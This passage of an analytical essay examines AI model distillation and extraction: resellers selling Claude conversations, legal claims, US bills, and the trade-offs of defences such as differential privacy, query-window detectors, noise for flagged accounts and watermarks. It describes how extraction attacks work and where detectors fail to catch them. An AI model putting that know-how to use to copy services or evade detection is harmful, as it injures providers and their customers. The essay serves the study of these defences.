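
The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. Adding the price of the replies probably wouldn't change the total much. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. If distillation saved DeepSeek a lot of money, it did so by letting the company skip research, whose cost is far harder to estimate.

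Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. If the companies had made these advances on their own, that would suggest the controls weren't working. Anthropic may be right, but it has an interest in the answer, both as a competitor and as a supporter of the controls.

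In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model with and without the American models' replies, but only the accused companies have what they need to run it.

### Conversations for sale

A company can also train on a model's replies without querying the model. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) reports that about six tenants of a Beijing office building sell access to American models. Resellers like these advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward each customer's request to Claude or ChatGPT through an account registered abroad.

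The reseller's computers handle both the request and the reply, so the reseller can keep copies. When a programmer asks for help with a bug, the reseller gets the faulty program, the question and Claude's solution, which is the kind of example a student model learns from. Such examples are also more useful than much of what an extractor could invent, because thousands of paying customers with real problems write the prompts. The reseller can then sell the conversations to a company that is training a model.

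Martindale reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that it is hard to prevent someone from buying other people's conversations. The buyer has no account for the model owner to close. The buyer's query budget Q is zero, but the buyer may have millions of query-and-answer pairs. A threat model that defines the adversary as someone with a customer's access would exclude this buyer.

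The customers may be harmed too, because their source code, business plans and medical questions may enter the training set of a company they have never heard of, much as Mestre feared in the Copenhagen dispute. If the student model memorises a passage, another company's customers might extract it. The customers' requests also help hide the distillation. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 false accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closes such an account, it may cut off a customer who had no part in the distillation.

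The same could happen to the diagnostic service. Suppose a reseller registers as one clinic, offers cheap access to fifty small practices and saves everything that passes through. It then sells the rival measurements from 50,000 real patients, each paired with the probability the firm's service returned. The rival gets realistic inputs that it could not invent, and every query came from a doctor with a patient.

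### Which claims can each party make?

| Party | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Breach of the terms of service | Binds only those who accepted the terms |
| Model owner | Theft of trade secrets | Customers are supposed to see the answers |
| Model owner | Copyright in the answers | The answers have no human author |
| Data owner | Copyright in the training text | Training may be fair use, and facts have no protection |
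| People described in the data | Data-protection law | They may never learn that a model used their data |
| End-user | Contract or data-protection law, against whoever kept the queries | A reseller may be abroad and anonymous |

The model owner's simplest legal claim is breach of contract, because its terms can forbid certain uses of the model's answers even if it doesn't own them. But someone who buys conversations from a reseller never accepted those terms, though the model owner could sue the reseller if it can find them.

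A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. US law lets people take apart a lawfully obtained product to see how it works, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. The rival, which lied on its registration form, is therefore in a worse legal position than the clinic that saved its answers. Mondaq considers the law on distillation unsettled. The hidden reasoning in the OpenAI case seems more likely to qualify for protection than ordinary replies, since OpenAI withheld the reasoning and sold the replies.

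The owner also has to show that a competitor's abilities came from the owner's model. 虎嗅网's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists this requirement as a weakness of American trade-secret law. It adds that prosecutors can seldom reach people overseas who break the computer-fraud statute.

Copyright helps the model owner least. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that it protects works by human authors, a rule that a US appeals court applied to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training on them doesn't infringe copyright. Copyright also doesn't cover ideas or methods of operation, and a student model mostly copies its teacher's behaviour. The law firm Fenwick adds in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that the student may have an entirely different architecture.

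In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant thinks the owner couldn't claim copyright in its selection of training texts either. Scraping whatever is on the internet is hardly a creative selection, and the model's answers don't reveal what the owner selected. Most of the texts also belong to other people, many of whom are suing the AI companies.

Those people have copyright in what they wrote, but the hospital group has none in a blood pressure reading, because copyright covers original expression, not facts. The group relies on its contract with the firm, so it would have no agreement to enforce against the rival if the rival's copy exposed a patient. The patient might have a claim under data-protection law, which in Europe gives people rights over information about them whoever holds it, but would first have to discover the leak.

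### Two bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would use sanctions and export controls against foreign extractors and publish a list of them. A Taiwanese news report of 29 July, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), said that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection. 虎嗅网 had reported on 10 July that the full House had passed it, but may have confused this with the committee's vote. The bill was not law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

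何 reports two main criticisms of the bill. The first is that it relies heavily on breach of the terms of service to define extraction. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company could in effect widen a federal offence by editing its website. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of capabilities. The second criticism is that the government could put a company on the public list based on an AI company's accusation. Critics want a public summary of the evidence for each entry.

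Nationality aside, the rival would fall under both definitions, because it both lied and copied. The definitions would differ on the clinic that trained on its saved answers. The clinic may have broken its contract, but it registered honestly, so the critics' definition would leave the matter to an ordinary civil suit. This seems to me the better line for sanctions, but it would also exempt a foreign company that distilled the model openly under its own name.

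A milder, bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance would help companies recognise and resist extraction, but it would not settle who owns a model's answers.

### Can model owners object to what they did themselves?

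On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice intervened in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. It argued that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, so the developer needs no permission, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". Eight days later the security agencies issued their advisory against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the US government cannot consistently take both positions.

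Willems (2025) had already argued in *The Fair Use Paradox* that a convincing defence of training weakens the companies' complaint about distillation. The companies say that a model learns from a book without replacing it, and that nobody should need a licence to learn. A distiller can say the same about learning from a model's replies.

If this symmetry holds, the two practices deserve the same treatment, but that could mean allowing both or forbidding both. A novelist suing OpenAI could consistently agree with OpenAI that distillation is theft.

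One reply is that distillers broke a contract. Customers have to accept the terms before opening an account, whereas OpenAI never made an agreement with most of the people whose writing it used. This difference matters legally, but it matters less morally because it favours people who can put a login page in front of their work over people who publish openly. Many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying, and a company that ignored those terms has a weak case for insisting that others follow its own.

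The false accounts are a better ground for complaint, since deception is wrong whatever the deceiver does with the replies. But this objection applies only to how the companies got the replies, not to training on replies obtained honestly. An American court made the same distinction for books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where authors claimed that Anthropic had used their work unlawfully. The judge ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. In IPKat's *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a blogger on intellectual property admits to laughing at Anthropic's complaint about distillation. The mockery is fair, though a company's own misconduct doesn't make fraud against it acceptable.

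Anthropic's safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computers. A newspaper article has no such safeguards to lose, so the two cases differ here. But the danger comes from a capable model without protections, and a company can build one without distilling anything. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much distillation adds to what a company could build without it, which Sokhansanj wants established first. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* accepts that public safety can justify secure access and the prosecution of unlawful conduct, but not wider intellectual property rights for AI companies.

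Model owners can also argue that a distilled model does the same job as its teacher and competes for the same customers, while a chatbot doesn't replace most of the novels it learned from. American courts consider both purpose and market harm when deciding fair use. The argument is weaker against newspapers, whose readers may be content with a chatbot's summary. But fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and a distiller hardly needs that defence if the replies have no copyright. On copyright alone, writers therefore have a stronger case against model owners than model owners have against distillers.

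The diagnostic firm is in a better position than OpenAI or Anthropic because it trained on the hospital group's records under a contract. The rival can't accuse the firm of taking data without the data owner's permission, though the patients still could if the hospital group never asked for their permission.

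## Does a defence for one party protect the others?

The diagnostic firm can sue the rival only after the rival has copied its model, so it has good reason to build defences into the service itself. The hospital group, the patients and the clinics must then accept the defences the firm chooses. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing defences, points out that most defences address a single risk, although a model in use may face several at once. Combining defences may weaken them or make the model less useful.

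A defence can also hurt people it was never meant to affect. Suppose the firm uses adversarial training against the fraudster, retraining its model on altered records so that small changes to the measurements no longer cause errors. In an earlier survey of such side effects, Duddu and colleagues report that adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to membership inference. The firm's defence against fraud would therefore weaken patients' privacy, because the insurer could more easily tell whether the hospital group had treated an applicant.

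### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the strongest protection available to the data owner. It limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible results,

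Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T] + δ

(This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in the definition of extraction.) When ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and training gives almost the same distribution of results with or without the record. The small number δ, often one in 100,000, allows for rare failures of the bound set by e^ε.

The definition translates directly into a limit on the insurer. Let T be the set of models that would lead the insurer to conclude that a certain man was in the hospital group's records. If D contains his record and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the insurer's true-positive rate for him, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate. Therefore

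true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, an insurer that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7 per cent of patients. With ε = 6, e^ε is about 403, so the formula sets no useful limit at that error rate. The limit holds for every patient, including the most unusual, rather than only on average over many records.

The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent. At each step, the trainer computes each record's contribution separately and scales down any that exceeds a fixed size, then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution.

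### Why a private model can still be copied

Let g stand for everything the rival does to make its copy, from choosing queries to training on the answers. The copy is then g(A(D)), a further computation on a model that differential privacy already covers. For any set T of possible copies, let T* be the set of original models that g would turn into a member of T. Then

Pr[g(A(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D) ∈ T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ T*] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(A(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

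As long as the rival has no other source of information about D, the copy satisfies the same privacy guarantee as the original, however many queries the rival sends and however closely the copy matches the original. The patients therefore lose no further privacy when the rival succeeds.

However, the inequality does not limit how closely the copy can match the original. The researchers who attacked Amazon's and BigML's services in 2016 gave the extreme example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting thirty-input model reveals nothing about anybody, but the rival could copy it exactly with thirty-one queries.

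Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, deliberately copied private models to build one that reads hospital discharge notes and assigns standard diagnosis codes. They trained two teacher models with differential privacy on 44,778 notes. One wrote artificial notes, and the other scored them for the 50 most common codes. Each teacher used half the total ε, because the privacy losses of two models trained on the same records add up. A student model a third of the teachers' size then learned from the artificial notes and scores, without seeing a real record.

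With ε = 6, the student scored 0.330 and its teacher 0.321 on a measure where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrongly assigned codes lower the score. A membership attack on the student did no better than guessing. The privacy guarantee carried over to the student, as it mathematically should, but it did not stop the student from matching its teacher.

The same design trained without differential privacy scored 0.521, so privacy reduced the model's performance by more than a third. In hospitals, that would mean more wrongly coded patients. Dufour and Duncan's membership attack was also weak against the unprotected model, scoring 0.565 where 0.5 is guessing. A hospital could reasonably doubt that closing such a small leak justified the loss in performance. Differential privacy may still be justified because its guarantee also covers the most exposed patients and attacks nobody has invented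 yet, though at ε = 6 the guarantee is loose.

### Stealing differentially private models

Liu, Wen and colleagues tested this directly by retraining the simplest of their image classifiers with DP-SGD and repeating the attacks on it. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without differential privacy first, then with it.

| Pictures | Service's accuracy | Correct membership guesses | Copy's agreement with service |
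|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 90% → 83% | 55.9% → 50.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Faces, sorted by race | 82% → 70% | 62.6% → 50.0% | 90.7% → 84.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 71% → 65% | 64.5% → 50.0% | 80.3% → 90.3% |
| Animals and vehicles | 52% → 35% | 77.4% → 50.1% | 66.3% → 50.1% |

Membership inference became no better than guessing in all four cases. The formal guarantees were very loose, with e^ε between about 170 and 14,000, so the result shows only that these particular attacks failed, and better ones might still succeed.

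The results for the model owner are mixed. The celebrity-face model became much easier to copy, probably because the noise stopped it from memorising particular pictures and left a simpler pattern to imitate. The animal and vehicle model became harder to copy, but it had also lost a third of its accuracy, so it was less valuable to the owner. Attacks that reconstruct a typical member of a class or infer a person's attributes usually lost only a few percentage points, because they largely exploit general patterns, which differential privacy is meant to preserve.

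Liu, Wen and colleagues also tried a gentler defence, in which the owner distils its model into a smaller one and serves that instead. For the animals and vehicles, the share of correct membership guesses fell from 68.2 to 61.6 per cent while accuracy stayed the same, but the copy's agreement rose from 58.9 to 61.8 per cent. In a comparable medical service, this defence would slightly improve patients' privacy but make the firm's model slightly easier to copy.

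Distillation alone does not guarantee the privacy of training data, though. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* compared teacher and student language models, and where it found a clear difference, the teacher resisted the attacks better in seven cases out of ten. For Llama 3.1 8B and its student, Llama 3.2 3B, the attacks classified 16.3 per cent of the test examples correctly on the student but not on the teacher, and all of those examples were training records. A data owner whose records had no differential privacy would therefore have its own reason to want copying stopped.

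### Less informative answers

A firm can make its answers less useful to a copier by withholding information, for example by returning only labels. In the 2016 experiments, this multiplied the number of queries needed to copy a model by about 50 for two-class models and about 100 for models with more classes. Copying the models with more classes took 26,000 queries on average, which would cost $13 at the diagnostic firm's prices, and the copies still agreed with their targets on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs.

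The clinics would lose information worth more than $13. A clinic that wanted to recall every patient with more than a 20 per cent chance of disease couldn't do so if the service reported "no disease" for everybody below 50 per cent. Refusing incomplete queries, another measure the researchers suggested, would shut out clinics that lack the equipment for any one of the thirty measurements.

Rounding harms honest users much less, since doctors seldom need the later decimal places. In 2016 BigML rounded its scores to five decimal places, while Amazon gave up to 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five places did nothing to protect regression models. Rounding to two or three made the copies less exact, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attack used their scores to tell one leaf from another. For most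 classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely disrupted the attack.

Withholding confidence scores should also help protect the hospital group's typical patients from the insurer, since the usual membership attack relies on unusually confident answers. It may do little for patients with very unusual measurements, because a correct label can be revealing by itself.

### Watching the queries

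A provider can leave its model's answers unchanged and look for customers who seem to be copying the model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) presents a detector for language-model services. It evaluates queries in windows of 1,500, because a single extraction query often looks like an ordinary question.

A small language model first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the new window with samples of past honest traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

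MMD² = (average similarity within the new window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets contain the same mixture of topics, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the queries in the new window focus on a narrow subject, they resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and the result rises. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of honest queries with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

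Liu, Guo and Dong tried this on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with honest ones. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest windows and caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. It caught 93.7 per cent of windows when the attacker's share was a tenth, and 59 per cent when it was a twentieth. Another method caught 70.5 per cent when the share was a twentieth, but wrongly flagged 14.2 per cent of honest windows.

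At a false-alarm rate of only 0.3 per cent, a service with a million queries a day would fill about 667 windows of 1,500 queries and could expect two false alarms daily. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the culprit if the window mixes several customers. When a tenth of the queries are hostile, the other 1,350 came from innocent people, so the provider has to investigate further before it acts against anyone.

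Some honest customers may also trigger more false alarms than others. The honest test queries came from the same sources as the honest reference traffic, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to an honest customer who is unlike the others. A clinic that treats only one rare disease might trigger an alarm every week, and in an epidemic all the clinics might trigger alarms at once. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that honest traffic changes over time and that the reference has to be updated to match. The reference also has to be free of extraction queries. When they made up 5 per cent of it, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1 to 62.7 per cent.

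A clinic that the firm blocks by mistake loses the service until someone corrects the error. Every clinic also gives up some privacy, because the firm must be able to read its queries, which rules out private inference. The hospital group gains little protection, because the insurer can ask about an applicant with one realistic query, which comparing traffic would not detect.

### What altered answers cost each side

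A provider that hesitates to block a suspected attacker can instead make the account's answers less useful for training a copy, but honest customers may receive the same altered answers. For each combination of attack and defence, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, therefore measure how often the altered answers match the true model and how often the attacker's copy does. In one simulation, the altered answers matched 86 per cent of the time and the copy 92 per cent, so the defence hurt honest users more than the attacker. With a different alteration and different queries, the altered answers matched 98 per cent of the time and the copy 90 per cent.

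They also describe a case where a defence harms honest users and a copier equally. Suppose a service answers by coin toss on a fraction 2s of all inputs. Honest users then get the wrong answer on half of those, a fraction s of all inputs. Suppose also that a second plausible model gives the opposite answer to the true model on all the coin-toss inputs and the same answer everywhere else. The replies fit both models equally well, so a copier can only guess between them. The copier's error is 0 if it guesses right and 2s if it guesses wrong, which averages to s.

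Roughly speaking, a published defence called the boundary differentially private layer randomly flips labels close to the line where the model changes its answer. This applies the idea of differential privacy to the model's boundary instead of to the training records. Xian and colleagues read its published results as about 90 per cent accuracy for honest users and 62 per cent for a copier with 1,000 queries, though they attribute the copier's poor result to too few queries. In the diagnostic service, the patients near the boundary are the doubtful cases for whom a doctor most wants a second opinion. With the published settings, the service would reverse its answer for 48 per cent of them.

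### Noise for suspected accounts

Caliber, a system Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, alters answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged. The provider decides how much of the model's normal accuracy a flagged account should get. Caliber then calculates how much random noise to add to the model's internal scores to reach that level, adjusting for each model's sensitivity to noise.

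In one experiment, the service was a language model with 7 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice exam questions. The copier trained three smaller models on the service's scores for 12,042 questions. The table gives the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly. The columns on the right give the results when the flagged account received answers at 95, 85 or 75 per cent of the service's normal accuracy.

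| Model | Before copying | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Copy, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Copy, 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Copy, 3 billion | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the defence's strongest setting, the two larger copies ended up slightly worse than before the copying started. At the mildest setting, the defence barely affected them. It therefore works only at settings that badly damage the service.

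An honest customer on a flagged account suffers more than the copier. At the 75 per cent setting, the customer's answers are right 53.1 per cent of the time, down from 72.0. The largest copy is still right 62.9 per cent of the time, because it was fairly good to begin with. If the diagnostic model normally judged 90 patients in 100 correctly, a wrongly flagged clinic would get correct answers for only 67 or 68.

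Wang and colleagues say that providers should keep the method out of safety-critical settings, which would rule out the diagnostic service. They also ask providers to offer an appeal and to check whether the detector flags some groups of customers unfairly. They note that customers who use the full scores notice the noise at milder settings than those who read only the top answer.

But they also say the milder penalty is a reason for a provider to flag customers more aggressively than it could if it banned them. This would harm more honest customers, though each would lose less than with a ban. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many more honest customers the provider flags, which their experiments don't measure.

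### Altering the text of replies

*DistillGuard* (March 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off for natural-language replies, testing nine versions of four defences on its Qwen teacher and student models.

Rewording the replies gave no protection. With the heaviest rewording, the student's mathematics score rose from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent, while the service's own programming score fell by about 12 per cent because the rewording broke some of the code. Replacing 30 per cent of the replies with deliberately wrong ones lowered the service's mathematics score by almost a quarter, but the student's by only 1.2 percentage points. The student's conversation score did fall, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Cutting long replies short made little difference to the student.

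Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect. The student's mathematics score fell to 31.4 per cent, well below its score before the experiment, but its programming score did not fall. The service's own mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent.

This last figure is surprising, because the defence in *DistillGuard* deletes the working after the teacher has written it, which should leave a correct final answer correct. The steep fall suggests that many answers were lost or damaged along with the working. If so, the student was learning from bad answers as well as answers without working, and the experiment may exaggerate both the protection and the harm to customers. A service that hides its reasoning but delivers the full answer would probably hurt its customers less, though they still could not check the steps.

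In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (May 2026), Diao, Gai and colleagues propose a defence designed to avoid hurting ordinary customers at all. Normally a language model makes fresh random draws for every reply. Under their method, the draws depend on the topic of the question and on how many times that account has asked about the topic. Two accounts that each ask their first question about quadratic equations therefore get replies based on the same draws. A customer with one account sees the usual variety, but somebody who collects replies through many accounts gets a lot of near-repetition.

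In the simplest case, the model takes no prompts and just generates samples. If K accounts each collect T independent samples, a standard bound on the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). If every account receives the same T samples, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 50 accounts, this makes the bound about seven times as large as it would be with independent samples.

The effect on language models was smaller but clear. A student that solved 43.6 per cent of school mathematics problems before training reached 73.4 per cent with normal replies and 62.7 per cent with linked ones, so the defence removed about a third of the gain. The honest customers who lose out are those who deliberately use many accounts, such as academics running a large evaluation, because they would get less varied replies than they expected. Diao and colleagues suggest giving them approved access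 without the linking.

This defence can't help the diagnostic firm, whose logistic regression makes no random draws. It doesn't help writers or publishers either, because each account still gets replies with the same probabilities, so a customer with one account can extract a memorised passage as easily as before.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared ten defences in their October 2026 benchmark. Three altered the model's replies to make them less useful for training. One of these steers the model towards words that mislead a student model. It weakened an attack that builds its questions from templates and follow-ups, but hardly affected two attacks that use a fixed pool of questions. A defence that rewrites the model's reasoning had more consistent but modest effects. The detectors had a similar weakness. Liu, Guo and Dong's method recognised the template-based attack but could hardly tell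 questions from the fixed pool apart from honest users' questions. The near-perfect detection reported in their own paper therefore doesn't extend to every extraction attack.

### The agencies' advice

The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommended in a September 2026 advisory that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that distillers gain less from them.

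An honest customer who doesn't notice that the service is giving subtly worse answers will keep paying full price and relying on them. A programmer, for example, might spend a day looking for a bug that the service put there on purpose. If the company closed the customer's account instead, the customer would know that something had happened and could complain or go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues want customers to be able to appeal, but this doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to appeal against.

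Such customers could outnumber the distillers even with a good detector, because honest accounts are far more common. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Few small businesses run such checks, so a subtle change may deceive honest customers for longer than it deceives the distillers.

The advice makes more sense for some alterations than for others. Linking the random draws leaves each reply as good as before, and withholding the reasoning removes information without making the answer false. Deliberate errors are much harder to justify, particularly since they barely reduced the student's mathematical or programming ability in *DistillGuard*'s tests. A company that suspects a customer could also tell them so and limit the account openly. It would give up the chance to waste a distiller's money, but an innocent customer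 would know that they were under suspicion and that their service was limited.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's replies. For example, the provider might use a secret rule to make the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers wouldn't notice the pattern, but a test can detect it in enough text. A student model trained on the replies may learn the same pattern. Diao and colleagues cite research that found such traces even when watermarked text made up only a small part of the student's training data.

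Hiding signals in replies gives the model owner evidence to use afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the copying. In the October benchmark, a student trained on ordinary replies averaged 58.3 per cent on six tests, and students trained on replies with three kinds of hidden signal averaged between 56.3 and 60.3 per cent. The evidence was also unreliable. One kind of signal often left no trace in the student, and another sometimes gave a weaker reading for students trained on marked replies than for students trained on unmarked ones. A separate method compares models' answers to test questions without marking any replies, but it couldn't consistently distinguish copies from unrelated models.

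Even a clear trace shows only that the student learned from the marked text. Customers publish chatbots' replies on web pages, and a company that gathers those pages may train on them without ever querying the service. Such a company would need a chance to explain where its training text came from.

A watermark does not protect the data owner. If the rival's copy revealed the history of one of the hospital group's patients, a watermark might help show whose model the rival had copied, but it would not undo the disclosure. Honest users are affected little, since most watermarks only slightly change the choice of words.

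### Who gains and who pays

| Defence | Data owner and patients | Model owner | Honest end-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Protected from attacks on single records, even through a copy | Not protected from copying; sells a less accurate model | Get less accurate answers |
| Adversarial training | More exposed to membership inference | Harder to fool with altered inputs | Protected from some fraud |
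| Serving a distilled model | Slightly safer in some tests, less safe in others | Sometimes slightly easier to copy | Notice little change |
| Withheld or rounded scores | Probably safer, except for unusual patients | Copying a simple model can cost up to 100 times as many queries | Lose probabilities they may need |
| Query monitoring | Little help against an attack that needs few queries | Warned of large-scale copying, but not of every kind | Lose some privacy; risk false alarms |
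| Noise for flagged accounts | No benefit shown | Copies are worse at strong settings | Get wrong answers if wrongly flagged |
| Removed reasoning | No benefit shown | Copies are worse at mathematics | Can't check the steps |
| Linked random draws | No benefit | Copying through many accounts yields less | Lose variety only if they pool accounts |
| Watermarks | No benefit | May be able to prove copying afterwards | Get slightly different wording |
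| Private inference | No benefit | Harder to spot copying | Keep queries private, but wait longer for answers |
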